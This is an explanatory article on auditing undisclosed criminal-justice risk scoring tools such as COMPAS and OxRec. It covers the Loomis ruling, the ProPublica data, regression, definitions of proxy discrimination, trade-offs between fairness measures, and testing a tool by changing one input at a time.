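# Debugging black-box risk assessment tools: how to audit a scoring model whose internals are not disclosed

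## How risk scores are made and what an outsider can see

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance that the person will reoffend or miss a court date. Probation and parole departments adopted these tools first, to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them, and judges began using them later. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, that courts in nine American states were giving the scores to judges at sentencing and that officials in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, were using them to set bond amounts.

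Some of these tools are black boxes, meaning an auditor cannot read the formula because the owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed in 1998.

### From questionnaire to score

Eric Loomis came before a court in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence investigation, a background report on the defendant, which included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis later appealed, so what happened next is recorded in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

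A COMPAS assessment begins with a questionnaire, whose questions are called items. Staff complete it from the criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report included 21 items with their answers, including five or more returns to custody while on parole, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and twelve earlier arrests. The software combines related items into subscales. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Criminal Involvement uses four items, History of Noncompliance five, History of Violence nine and Substance Abuse ten. Northpointe has published which items belong to which subscale, but little about how the software combines the answers.

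The next step produces the raw score, the number that the formula gives before any ranking. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, copied the formula for violent reoffending from Northpointe's documentation. With the weights numbered to keep them apart, it reads:

> violent raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation/education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

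The minus signs mean that a higher age, now or at the first arrest, lowers the score. The formula for general reoffending replaces the violence and noncompliance subscales with ones for criminal involvement and substance abuse. Northpointe prints every weight as the same letter *w* and withholds the values, so a reader can tell whether each term raises or lowers the score but not by how much. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections warns its staff that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. This happens because four of the five terms in the violence formula have nothing to do with violence.

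Sources disagree about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues first wrote that it rests on 137 variables from the questionnaire, then changed this to "up to 137" in the 2020 journal version of their article. After a paper in the journal *Science Advances* also used the figure of 137, equivant, the company responsible for COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only", which it did not name. The company said most of the 137 are needs factors, which help staff plan treatment and play no part in the prediction. The *Practitioners Guide* gives 25 items for the general score and 28 for the violent score.

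These counts are roughly compatible. The whole questionnaire may have 137 items, of which 25 to 28 are used in a given risk score, after the software combines them into about half a dozen terms (five in the formula above). The 25 to 28 figure is the useful one for an auditor, because a clerk can mistype any of those answers and any of them may carry information about race or income.

Judges and probation officers normally see a decile score from 1 to 10, which shows where a person's raw score ranks within a comparison population called the norm group. Northpointe drew its norm data from more than 30,000 assessments made between January 2004 and November 2005 at prisons, jails, parole and probation offices across the United States. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A person in decile 4 therefore scores lower than about 60 percent of the norm group. The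 decile does not give a probability of reoffending, and a person with a low decile could still be dangerous if the norm group consisted of very violent people.

Converting raw scores to deciles also obscures how far apart the raw scores are. In Northpointe's composite norm group, a general raw score of 0.1 falls in decile 7 and one of 0.3 in decile 8, so an increase of 0.2 moves a person from medium to high risk. Raw scores of 0.7 and 1.8 both fall in decile 10. An auditor who has only deciles will miss large changes at the ends of the scale and see small changes in the middle as jumps.

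Loomis's bar chart had three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and all three were in the high range. The presentence report included a caution that risk scores should not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his record on supervision, and the risk assessment. The judge then imposed two sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

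### OxRec, a published formula in closed software

The second tool, OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), has a public formula. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service has used it since 2018, more recently over 43,500 times a year, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), the report on a 2025 investigation by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security. The Dutch version uses thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex, income, drug misuse and a score for their neighbourhood. Each answer raises or lowers a total. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Another formula converts the total into a percentage and a risk band. For general reoffending, under 30 percent is low and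 over 50 percent is high.

The Swedish original also had an input for migration background. The Dutch version neutralises this input by giving everyone 30.75 percent of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. Probation officers see the percentages and the band but not the weights, and outsiders could not inspect the software that calculated the scores. When the inspectors read its source code, they found that it had differed from the published formula since 2018.

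### Why formulas stay secret, and what the Loomis court decided

Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so vendors commonly write confidentiality terms into their contracts with public agencies. The usual defence of this secrecy is that companies will not pay for research that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept this argument in general and note that COMPAS took years of sociological work. But they doubt that it justifies keeping COMPAS secret, because simple models based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does, and academics have built them at no cost to the courts.

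Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his constitutional right to due process, which entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information. He said that nobody can check the accuracy of a score without knowing how the software weighs the factors. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the United States Supreme Court held that a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not seen denied the defendant due process.

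The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could check the 21 answers for mistakes, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This reasoning addresses errors in the inputs but not errors in how the software processes them. If the software had applied a wrong weight, the score could have been wrong even with all 21 answers correct, and Loomis would have had no way to find out.

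The court upheld the sentence but fenced in the use of the tool. A Wisconsin judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor on whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

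- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
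- Northpointe designed the tool for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, added that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but the majority had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining the tool.

Loomis also objected to the use of sex, and because the scoring method was secret, the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis said that COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor, while the State said that men and women get the same assessment and that the software only ranks each person against a norm group of the same sex. Northpointe's guide confirms that the default norm groups are sex-specific, and the published formula has no term for sex. This supports the State's account but does not prove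 it.

The two uses of sex have opposite effects. Including sex in the formula, as OxRec does, raises a man's score. Ranking him only against other men lowers his decile if men have higher raw scores on average, because he is then compared with a higher-scoring group. The court did not settle which account was right. It held that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate, that this serves both defendants and the justice system, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Because Loomis had not raised an equal protection claim, the court did not decide whether a statistically accurate distinction between men and women would survive one.

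### The ladder of access

An auditor's access determines what they can establish. An auditor with records-only access has past scores and some facts about the people who received them, but cannot submit new cases. These records can show that two groups get different scores, but the auditor has to infer why. An auditor with query access can submit invented cases and see the scores. With that access, an auditor could have quickly settled the dispute over sex in *Loomis* by entering the same answers twice, once for a man and once for a woman, and comparing the raw scores.

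Documentation is the maker's description of the tool, ranging from a list of items to, at best, the complete formula. It is reliable only to the extent that the software follows it, and for seven years OxRec's software did not. Training data are the records from which the maker derived the weights. An auditor can use them to check whether the people in those records resemble the people the tool now scores. For example, Swedish prisoners of the 2000s are an imperfect match for Dutch suspects in 2025. With the source code, an auditor can check the calculation line by line.

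The rungs need not come in that order. The public had the full formula for OxRec but could not see the code. For COMPAS, it had records from one Florida county and documentation that omitted the weights, so outsiders are on the lowest rung with a partial view of a higher one. Northpointe released neither its data nor its code, and the public could not submit test cases. Staff at an agency that licenses COMPAS enter answers and receive scores every day, so they could also test it with invented answers unless the contract forbids it.

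### The Broward County data

Nearly all outside work on COMPAS relies on one dataset. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Most defendants there answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). ProPublica then made its data public online.

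The records include scores, age, sex, race, criminal history and later charges, but not the completed questionnaires. Rudin and colleagues added probation records from the county clerk's office, then counted how many of each subscale's items they could reconstruct.

| Subscale | Score it feeds | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| Substance Abuse | General | 0 of 10 |
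| Vocation/Education | General and violent | 0 of 12 |
| History of Violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of Noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |

Apart from the two age terms, an outsider can thus recover 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one. The rest are unmeasured inputs, which the tool uses but the auditor's data don't include. They are not missing at random. Police and court records contain criminal history but not what people said about work, schooling and drugs. One question is how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status.

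Two of ProPublica's cases show why it is hard for an outsider to tell what produced a score. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had four juvenile misdemeanours on record and received a score of 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and received a 3 after shoplifting tools. The two differ in race, but they also differ in age, and the published formula gives younger people higher scores. They may also differ in any of the answers that no outsider has seen. Researchers use regression to separate these influences across thousands of people.

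### Regression in plain words

A regression finds the formula that comes closest to reproducing an outcome from a set of inputs. In the simplest kind, linear regression, the formula is a weighted sum. An auditor of COMPAS might fit

> raw score ≈ a + b₁ × age + b₂ × prior arrests + b₃ × Black

where the last input is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for everyone else. The computer picks the values of *a* and the *b*'s that make the errors as small as possible over all the records, usually by minimising the sum of their squares. Each *b* is a coefficient. It gives the change in the predicted score when its input goes up by one and the other inputs in the formula stay where they are. If b₂ came out at 0.05, each additional arrest would go with a raw score 0.05 higher among people of the same age and race.

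Other kinds of regression use the same weighted sum but convert it to a different quantity. Logistic regression, used for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a person scored medium or high, converts it to a probability. OxRec's weights come from a Cox regression, which models how soon an event happens. The exponential of each coefficient is a multiplier on the predicted rate of that event. The 0.4117 for drug misuse multiplies the predicted rate of violent reoffending by about 1.5, and the −1.364 for women gives a woman about 0.26 times the rate of an otherwise identical man.

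The maker of a risk assessment tool runs a regression on reoffending and uses the coefficients to calculate scores. An auditor who has only records runs a regression on the scores instead. The auditor's coefficients describe a pattern in those scores, which may or may not match how the tool calculates them.

Controlling for an input means including it in the regression, so that controlling for prior arrests compares Black and white defendants with equal numbers of arrests. An auditor can control only for inputs that are in the data. Suppose a tool adds 0.1 to the raw score for each arrest and 0.5 for having no job, and does not use race. Suppose also that, at every number of arrests, 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another are out of work. An auditor who knows arrests and group, but not employment, will find a coefficient of 0.2 for belonging to the first group (0.5 times the 40-point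 gap). In the middle of the COMPAS general scale, 0.2 is a whole decile. The coefficient correctly describes the scores, but it would be a mistake to read it as a race term in the formula. The Broward County data lack the employment answers, among others.

A regression can also go wrong by assuming the wrong shape for the relationship between an input and the score. Entering age as a linear term assumes that each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If the tool's scores actually drop steeply through a person's twenties and flatten out later, the straight line will be wrong at some ages, and any other input that differs between young and old people will absorb part of the error. Race is such an input if Black defendants in the data are younger on average than white defendants, and the dispute over whether COMPAS scores depend on race is in large part about how to model age.

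## What it means for a score to use a protected attribute

When people say that a risk assessment tool "uses" race, they can mean any of four things. Race may be an input to the score. The maker may have used race to work out the formula but left it out of the final version. Some other input, such as neighbourhood, may stand in for race. Or the scores may differ between racial groups, for whatever reason. The same four meanings apply to any protected attribute, which is a trait, such as race, sex or national origin, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Each meaning needs its own test, because a tool can pass one and fail another.

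### Direct use

Write *f* for the tool, *a* for the protected attribute and *x* for all the other facts about a person. The tool makes direct use of the attribute if changing it alone changes the score for at least one possible case:

> f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′) for some x

OxRec uses sex directly, because being a woman lowers the total score. A race field on a questionnaire does not by itself show that a score uses race, because the software may ignore what staff enter.

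A tool can also use an attribute directly without including it in the formula. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN, which has separate published scales for men and women. Neither scale contains a question about sex, but staff need to know a prisoner's sex to pick the scale. The scales give different points for some of the same answers, so changing only the prisoner's sex can change the score.

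On its 2012 settings, COMPAS uses sex directly in the decile score but, if the published formula is right, not in the raw score. That formula has no term for sex, but the decile depends on a norm group, and the default norm group is sex-specific. The alternatives listed in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, which cover prison and parole, jail, and probation, are also sex-specific. Suppose a raw score is higher than those of 72 percent of the women in the norm group but only 65 percent of the men. A woman with that score falls in decile 8, which is high risk, while a man with the same score falls in decile 7, which is medium risk.

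Broward County may have had different settings, because Rudin and colleagues describe the deciles there as normalised on a local population. An auditor could check this from records alone, since the county's data include both raw scores and deciles. If men and women with equal raw scores regularly receive different deciles, the county ranks the sexes separately.

### Use while building the tool

A maker can use the attribute to choose the weights and then produce a formula that doesn't take it as an input. Let *X* be the other facts about the people in the training data, *A* their protected attribute and *Y* whether they reoffended. The maker computes the weights *w* from all three, but the finished tool scores a new person from *x* alone:

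> w = fit(X, A, Y)
>
> score = f_w(x)

The maker used the protected attribute *A* in building the tool if leaving it out of the fit would have changed the weights. Nobody can detect this by changing the tool's inputs, because *A* is not one of them.

The Dutch version of OxRec is one such case. It gives everyone the same share of the weight for migration background, which adds the same constant to every total and so can't change anyone's rank. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the probation service neutralised that input because a tool that distinguished directly by ethnicity would violate Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. But the other weights still come from the model fitted to Swedish data, which included migration background as a variable.

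The inspectors objected to this on grounds of accuracy. Each weight in such a model depends on which other variables are included, so removing one properly means recalculating the remaining weights. The probation service did not do this, although it could have done so when the developer tested OxRec on Dutch data before the tool was introduced, or later with the records the service had collected since 2018.

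Refitting the model without migration background would have had a drawback that the inspectors don't discuss. Suppose a simple linear model gives a weight of 0.30 to low income and 0.20 to migration background, and half of the people with low incomes have a migration background, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. If the maker drops migration background and refits the model, the weight for low income rises by 0.08 (0.20 times the 40-percentage-point difference) to 0.38. That increase reflects migration background, but it is added to the score of everyone with a low income, whether or not they have a migration background. The Dutch workaround avoids this because low income keeps its original weight. Removing an attribute from the training data can therefore make a tool depend more on stand-ins for that attribute than leaving it in would.

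### Proxy use

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Almost every input does so to some degree, so a definition that prohibited all of them would leave nothing to predict with. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed a narrower definition. They treat the tool as a program and look for a component of it, meaning some intermediate result that the program computes on the way to its output. The program has proxy use of an attribute if one component meets two conditions:

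- **Association:** the component's value predicts the attribute, and the attribute predicts the component's value.
- **Influence:** changing the component's value, with everything else held fixed, can change the output.

One example is a bank that decides on home loans by zip code. Zip codes w₁ and w₂ are mostly white, and b₁ and b₂ are mostly Black. If the bank lends only in w₁ and w₂, the component "is the zip code w₁ or w₂?" matches race and decides the loan, so this is proxy use. If it lends only in w₁ and b₁, zip code still decides the loan, but the component "is it w₁ or b₁?" is not associated with race. The full zip code predicts race in both cases, so a test that checked only that direction would count both as proxy use. The association therefore has to run both ways, with the component predicting race and race predicting the component.

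A third bank tries to hide its discrimination by also making offers to people who show little interest in borrowing and would probably turn a loan down. Suppose it approves applicants from white zip codes if their interest is high and applicants from Black zip codes if their interest is low. If half of each group has high interest, the bank approves 50 percent of each. Its records show no racial disparity, even though it used zip code as a stand-in for race and offered loans to interested applicants only if they lived in white zip codes.

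#### Why the check needs the program's structure

To find the component, the auditor has to see how the program computes its result. One might hope to do without this and define proxy use from inputs and outputs alone. Datta and colleagues show that no such definition can meet four conditions that all look reasonable:

1. If the protected attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, that counts as use.
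2. Replacing an input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly does not remove the use.
3. Adding an input that has no effect makes no difference.
4. If the inputs are statistically independent of the attribute, there is no use.

These conditions conflict, as shown by a program that outputs 1 if a person's recorded race differs from the race their address suggests, and 0 otherwise. Changing the recorded race changes the output, so by condition 1 the program uses race. If addresses predict race perfectly and we replace the recorded race with the prediction, then by condition 2 the program still uses race. But it now compares the prediction with itself, so it outputs 0 for everyone. It has the same input-output behavior as a program that ignores its inputs, so by conditions 3 and 4 it uses none of its inputs, including race.

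Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining the program text, where the comparison is still visible. As a result, two programs with identical outputs can get different verdicts. For example, the third bank could rewrite its rule to handle each zip code on a separate line, and then no single component would match race exactly. Datta and colleagues also acknowledge that many components with weak influence can together have a strong one, and their search does not combine them. A clean result therefore means only that the program has no proxy use of the kind they define.

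In a weighted sum such as OxRec, every term is a component, and so is any group of terms added together, so income and neighbourhood could jointly count as a proxy even if neither did alone. An outsider can't carry out the check for COMPAS. Query access would show whether a particular answer influences the score, and survey data might show how closely that answer correlates with race, but the outsider still couldn't see how the software combines answers into subscales.

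#### How much association, and how much influence

Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues replace each yes-or-no condition with a measure and a threshold. For the association between a component *X* and an attribute *Z* they use

> d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent. Influence is the probability that the outcome changes when one person's value for the component is replaced with that of another person drawn at random.

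Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80 percent of one but only 20 percent of the other live in poor neighbourhoods. Most people would call neighbourhood a strong proxy here, but *d* is only 0.16. Suppose also that neighbourhood determines the risk band for 30 percent of people. A random replacement differs from the original half the time, so the influence is 0.15. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on thresholds that somebody has to choose. Datta and colleagues also leave it to human judgement whether a given proxy use is wrong, noting for instance that an employer or lender may have a business reason that excuses it.

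### OxRec's neighbourhood score and income

The Dutch dispute over OxRec began in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that the Dutch version doesn't ask about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selects on socioeconomic status, not race or origin. Both replies deny direct use of a protected attribute, but Van Dijck's complaint was that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The inspectors noted that neither reply explained why it would not.

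The inspectors returned to the question in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, where they applied a framework for risk profiling published by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The framework lists likely proxies for race or nationality, and two of OxRec's thirteen inputs, neighbourhood score and income level, are on the list. An agency may use such inputs only if it shows, among other things, that they improve the tool substantially, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The inspectors found that the probation service had not met these conditions, and that the framework therefore prohibits the current use of OxRec.

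The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score as having a "minimal impact", shifting the predicted probability by 0 to 2 percent on average. The inspectors used this defence against the service, arguing that an input with so little effect is unlikely to improve the tool substantially and therefore fails the first condition. In the terms of Datta and colleagues, a small shift suggests low influence, although even 2 points can move a person near the edge of a risk band into another band. The effect of leaving out income is unknown.

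The evidence for the other half of the definition is weaker. The inspectors relied on the institute's general list, and nobody had measured how closely either input correlates with migration background among the people the Dutch probation service scores. The label "likely proxy" is therefore a reasonable presumption that has not yet been confirmed.

State Secretary Van Bruggen gave the government's position in March 2026, after Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether it was responsible to drop proven risk factors out of fear of alleged discrimination (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). Van Bruggen answered that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, but that the neighbourhood score and income might discriminate indirectly, and that using them can be justified under strict conditions. The probation service was investigating, and would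 remove a variable only if it led to an unjustified distinction. Van Bruggen also agreed that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic, and that a statistical difference between groups is not automatically discrimination.

### Group disparity, and why error rates do not reveal use

A group disparity is any difference between groups in scores or error rates, whatever its cause. For average scores it means

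> average of f(x) in group a ≠ average of f(x) in group a′

A tool's error rates can differ by race even if the tool doesn't use race, wasn't built using race, and has no input that anyone would call a proxy for race. Rudin and colleagues give a simple example, a rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. They tested it on the Broward County data, where the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it missed white defendants about 10 points more often than Black defendants.

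Age is a proxy for race in this county only in a weak sense. If no input differed between the groups, the scores could not differ either, so every disparity in scores comes through some input that is associated with race. But age predicts a person's race poorly, and any threshold for association high enough to be useful would exclude it. The distinction between proxy use and mere disparity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the threshold the auditor sets.

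ProPublica's best-known finding about COMPAS was a disparity of this kind. Larson and colleagues reported that the tool was far more likely to misjudge Black defendants as higher risk, and more likely to misjudge white defendants as low risk. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016), the false positive rate, the share of people without a new charge whom the tool had rated medium or high, was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new charge whom it had rated low, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

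Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* rests partly on predictive parity, which means that a high rating is followed by reoffending equally often in each group. ProPublica had instead looked at how the tool had rated people who did or did not go on to reoffend. Chouldechova found that COMPAS comes close to predictive parity for Black and white defendants. Her figures can show both sides' case in one table, for 1,000 defendants of each race.

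| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 510 | 390 |
| – of whom rated medium or high | 367 | 203 |
| – of whom rated low (false negatives) | 143 | 187 |
| No new charge | 490 | 610 |
| – of whom rated medium or high (false positives) | 220 | 140 |
| Share of medium and high ratings followed by a new charge | 62% | 59% |

ProPublica objects that 220 out of 490 (45%) is a much larger share than 140 out of 610 (23%). Northpointe defends the score by citing the bottom row, where the two groups are nearly equal.

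The two standards conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a new charge: 51 percent and 39 percent. Let *p* be the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of high ratings that turn out right. Out of all defendants, the tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of all defendants, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without a new charge, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

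> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the other two measures were the same for both groups, with a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 38 percent. With these base rates, the false positive rate would still be 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Only a tool with no false positives could avoid this conflict. The base rates are also somewhat suspect because they count new charges, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference comes from policing, and a tool can have predictive parity for arrests without having it for crime.

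This equation holds however the tool works, whether it takes race as an input or flips a coin. Error rates alone therefore do not show whether a tool uses race. The age rule produces unequal error rates without using race, and a court could equalise the false positive rates in Broward County by using race directly, requiring a higher decile before it treats a Black defendant as high risk.

It is unclear how much of the COMPAS disparity age accounts for. Rudin and colleagues say in their abstract that an age-only model is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, but their chart shows a larger gap for COMPAS. Chouldechova's figures put the COMPAS gap in false positives at 22 points, about twice the gap of the age rule. Rudin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a simple model with age and the number of prior offences matched the COMPAS disparity. Chouldechova found that the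 gap in false positives persists among people charged with misdemeanours who have similar numbers of priors. This rules out the number of priors as the whole explanation, but the comparison does not control for age. The error rates therefore leave open whether COMPAS depends on race, which is why ProPublica also ran a regression on the scores.

### How the law divides the same ground

The four meanings of "use" fit the legal categories of discrimination only roughly. American law has two main categories, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute for a prohibited purpose. A disparate impact claim, as Datta and colleagues describe it, begins with significantly different outcomes, which the claimant must then tie to a practice that business necessity doesn't excuse. European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination,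 which is less favourable treatment because of the attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

| Meaning of use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Use while building the tool | No settled category | No settled category |
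| Proxy use | Disparate impact, or disparate treatment if the maker chose the proxy in order to target the group | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |
| Group disparity without use | The starting point of a disparate impact claim | May support a claim of indirect discrimination, unless justified |

The difference between the bottom two rows matters less in court than in an audit. Under both frameworks, a claimant first shows a disadvantage to a group and the court then considers whether it is justified, so the claimant need not prove that a component of the program matches race. Proof of proxy use still helps because it identifies the practice that causes the disparity and shows what the maker would have to change. The masked bank would escape a claim based only on approval rates, but a court that saw its program might well call the scheme disparate treatment.

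Disparate impact claims are also harder to bring against a sentencing tool than the table suggests, because they rest on statutes for particular fields, such as employment and housing. A defendant can instead invoke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that this requires showing a discriminatory purpose and that a disparity alone is not enough.

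Direct use is not always unlawful either. The law generally tolerates distinctions by sex more readily than distinctions by race, and Van Bruggen gave the difference in reoffending between men and women as an example of a difference that a tool may be justified in using, provided that somebody substantiates it. The Dutch inspectors accordingly objected to OxRec's use of neighbourhood score and income, which are at most proxies for race or nationality, but did not raise the same objection to sex, which OxRec uses directly. They also criticised the accuracy of the weights that the Swedish researchers fitted alongside migration background, but never considered whether those weights discriminate.

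## Changing one input at a time

An auditor with query access can test for direct use by submitting a case twice, changing only the protected attribute the second time, and comparing the scores. This deliberate change is called a perturbation. If it causes the score to change, the tool uses the attribute directly, because the definition requires only one such case. If the score stays the same in every case tried, it could still change in others. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the cases and working out how much an unchanged score rules out.

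### How to run the test

1. Draw cases at random from past assessments and remove the names.
2. Submit each case as it stands. Record the most detailed output on offer, such as a raw score or a percentage, along with the decile or risk band.
3. Change one field, leave the others as they were, and submit the case again.
4. Submit the original version once more, unchanged.

The last step shows whether the score would have changed anyway. A tool may have a random element, or the vendor may install a new version halfway through the audit. The auditor can tell these apart by resubmitting the same twenty or so cases every day, because random variation produces differences throughout the audit, while a new version produces them from a particular date onwards. A score may also change for a harmless reason, such as when the software calculates age from a date of birth and the person in the test case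 has had a birthday. If 2 percent of unchanged cases come back in a different risk band, then the same rate among altered cases is no evidence that the tool uses the attribute.

An auditor who changes one field should hold the others fixed but let the software's automatic steps run as usual. For example, an auditor who changes sex in COMPAS should let the software pick the norm group.

### Measuring the change

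Call the two groups A and B. For each case the auditor computes

> d = score as a member of B − score as a member of A

and summarises the *n* cases with two numbers:

> share changed = (number of cases where d ≠ 0) / n
>
> mean change = (sum of all d) / n

The auditor always subtracts in the same order, whichever group the person actually belongs to. Otherwise a tool that adds 5 points to everyone in group B would give differences of +5 for members of A and −5 for members of B, and the mean could be zero. For risk bands, the auditor counts how many cases move up and how many move down.

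The mean change in score can be zero even if the tool uses the attribute in every case, for example if being a woman adds 5 points in half the cases and subtracts 5 in the other half. The share of cases whose score changed would then be 100 percent.

The share comes from software engineering. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, called it the causal discrimination score and built a program, Themis, to estimate it. Themis needs only a description of the valid inputs. It generates a random case, tries the other values of the protected attribute until the output changes or the values run out, and repeats this with new cases.

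"Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination" reports the results of running Themis on twenty versions of eight decision programs, trained on census or credit data. Twelve of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these was a decision tree that predicted who earns more than $50,000, which its makers had tried to stop from discriminating by sex. Over the random cases, changing sex alone reversed its prediction 11.27 percent of the time, but its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points because the reversals in the two directions almost cancelled out. Changing race reversed the prediction in 38.40 percent of cases, though the makers had not tried to prevent discrimination by race in this version.

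Themis gives every combination of answers the same chance, so these are shares of possible records, not of people. Galhotra and colleagues call the same measure "apparent discrimination" when it is computed on a chosen set of cases, such as a company's real customers. That figure is usually more useful to a court or probation service, which is why the audit starts from past assessments.

### Checking that the test works

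If the score does not change, the tool may not use race, or the test may be broken. For instance, the software may overwrite the changed field from a stored record or return a saved score without recalculating it. The auditor should therefore run the same procedure on an input that the tool is known to use. Age is a candidate in almost every tool. The State of Oregon lists current age and gender among the inputs to its Public Safety Checklist, which estimates the chance of a new felony conviction.

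OxRec allows a stricter check, because the auditor can use the published weight for sex to predict how far the score should move. The multiplier for women is 0.26, so a man with a 20 percent risk of violent reoffending should drop to roughly 6 percent when the auditor re-enters him as a woman. This moves him from the medium band to the low band, which ends at 10 percent for violence. If his score stays at 20 percent, the auditor should repair the test before drawing any conclusion about other inputs.

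The change also has to be one that the tool can register. For example, American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to decide on release before trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), its score for a new arrest puts age into only two groups, 22 or younger and 23 or older. Changing a defendant's age from 40 to 30 therefore doesn't affect that score, even though the tool uses age.

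### Trying every combination

An auditor who can submit every possible case does not need to sample. The PSA has few enough possible cases for this. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, most with only two possible answers. Prior violent convictions and recent failures to appear have three levels each, and age has three bands once the separate cut-off for violence is included. That makes at most 1,728 combinations, which a clerk could enter in under 29 hours at one a minute.

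OxRec has about 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs, which is too many to enter by hand but few enough for the Dutch inspectors to have run them all by computer. COMPAS has far more. Even if each of the 26 items behind a score had only two possible answers, there would be 67 million combinations before counting ages.

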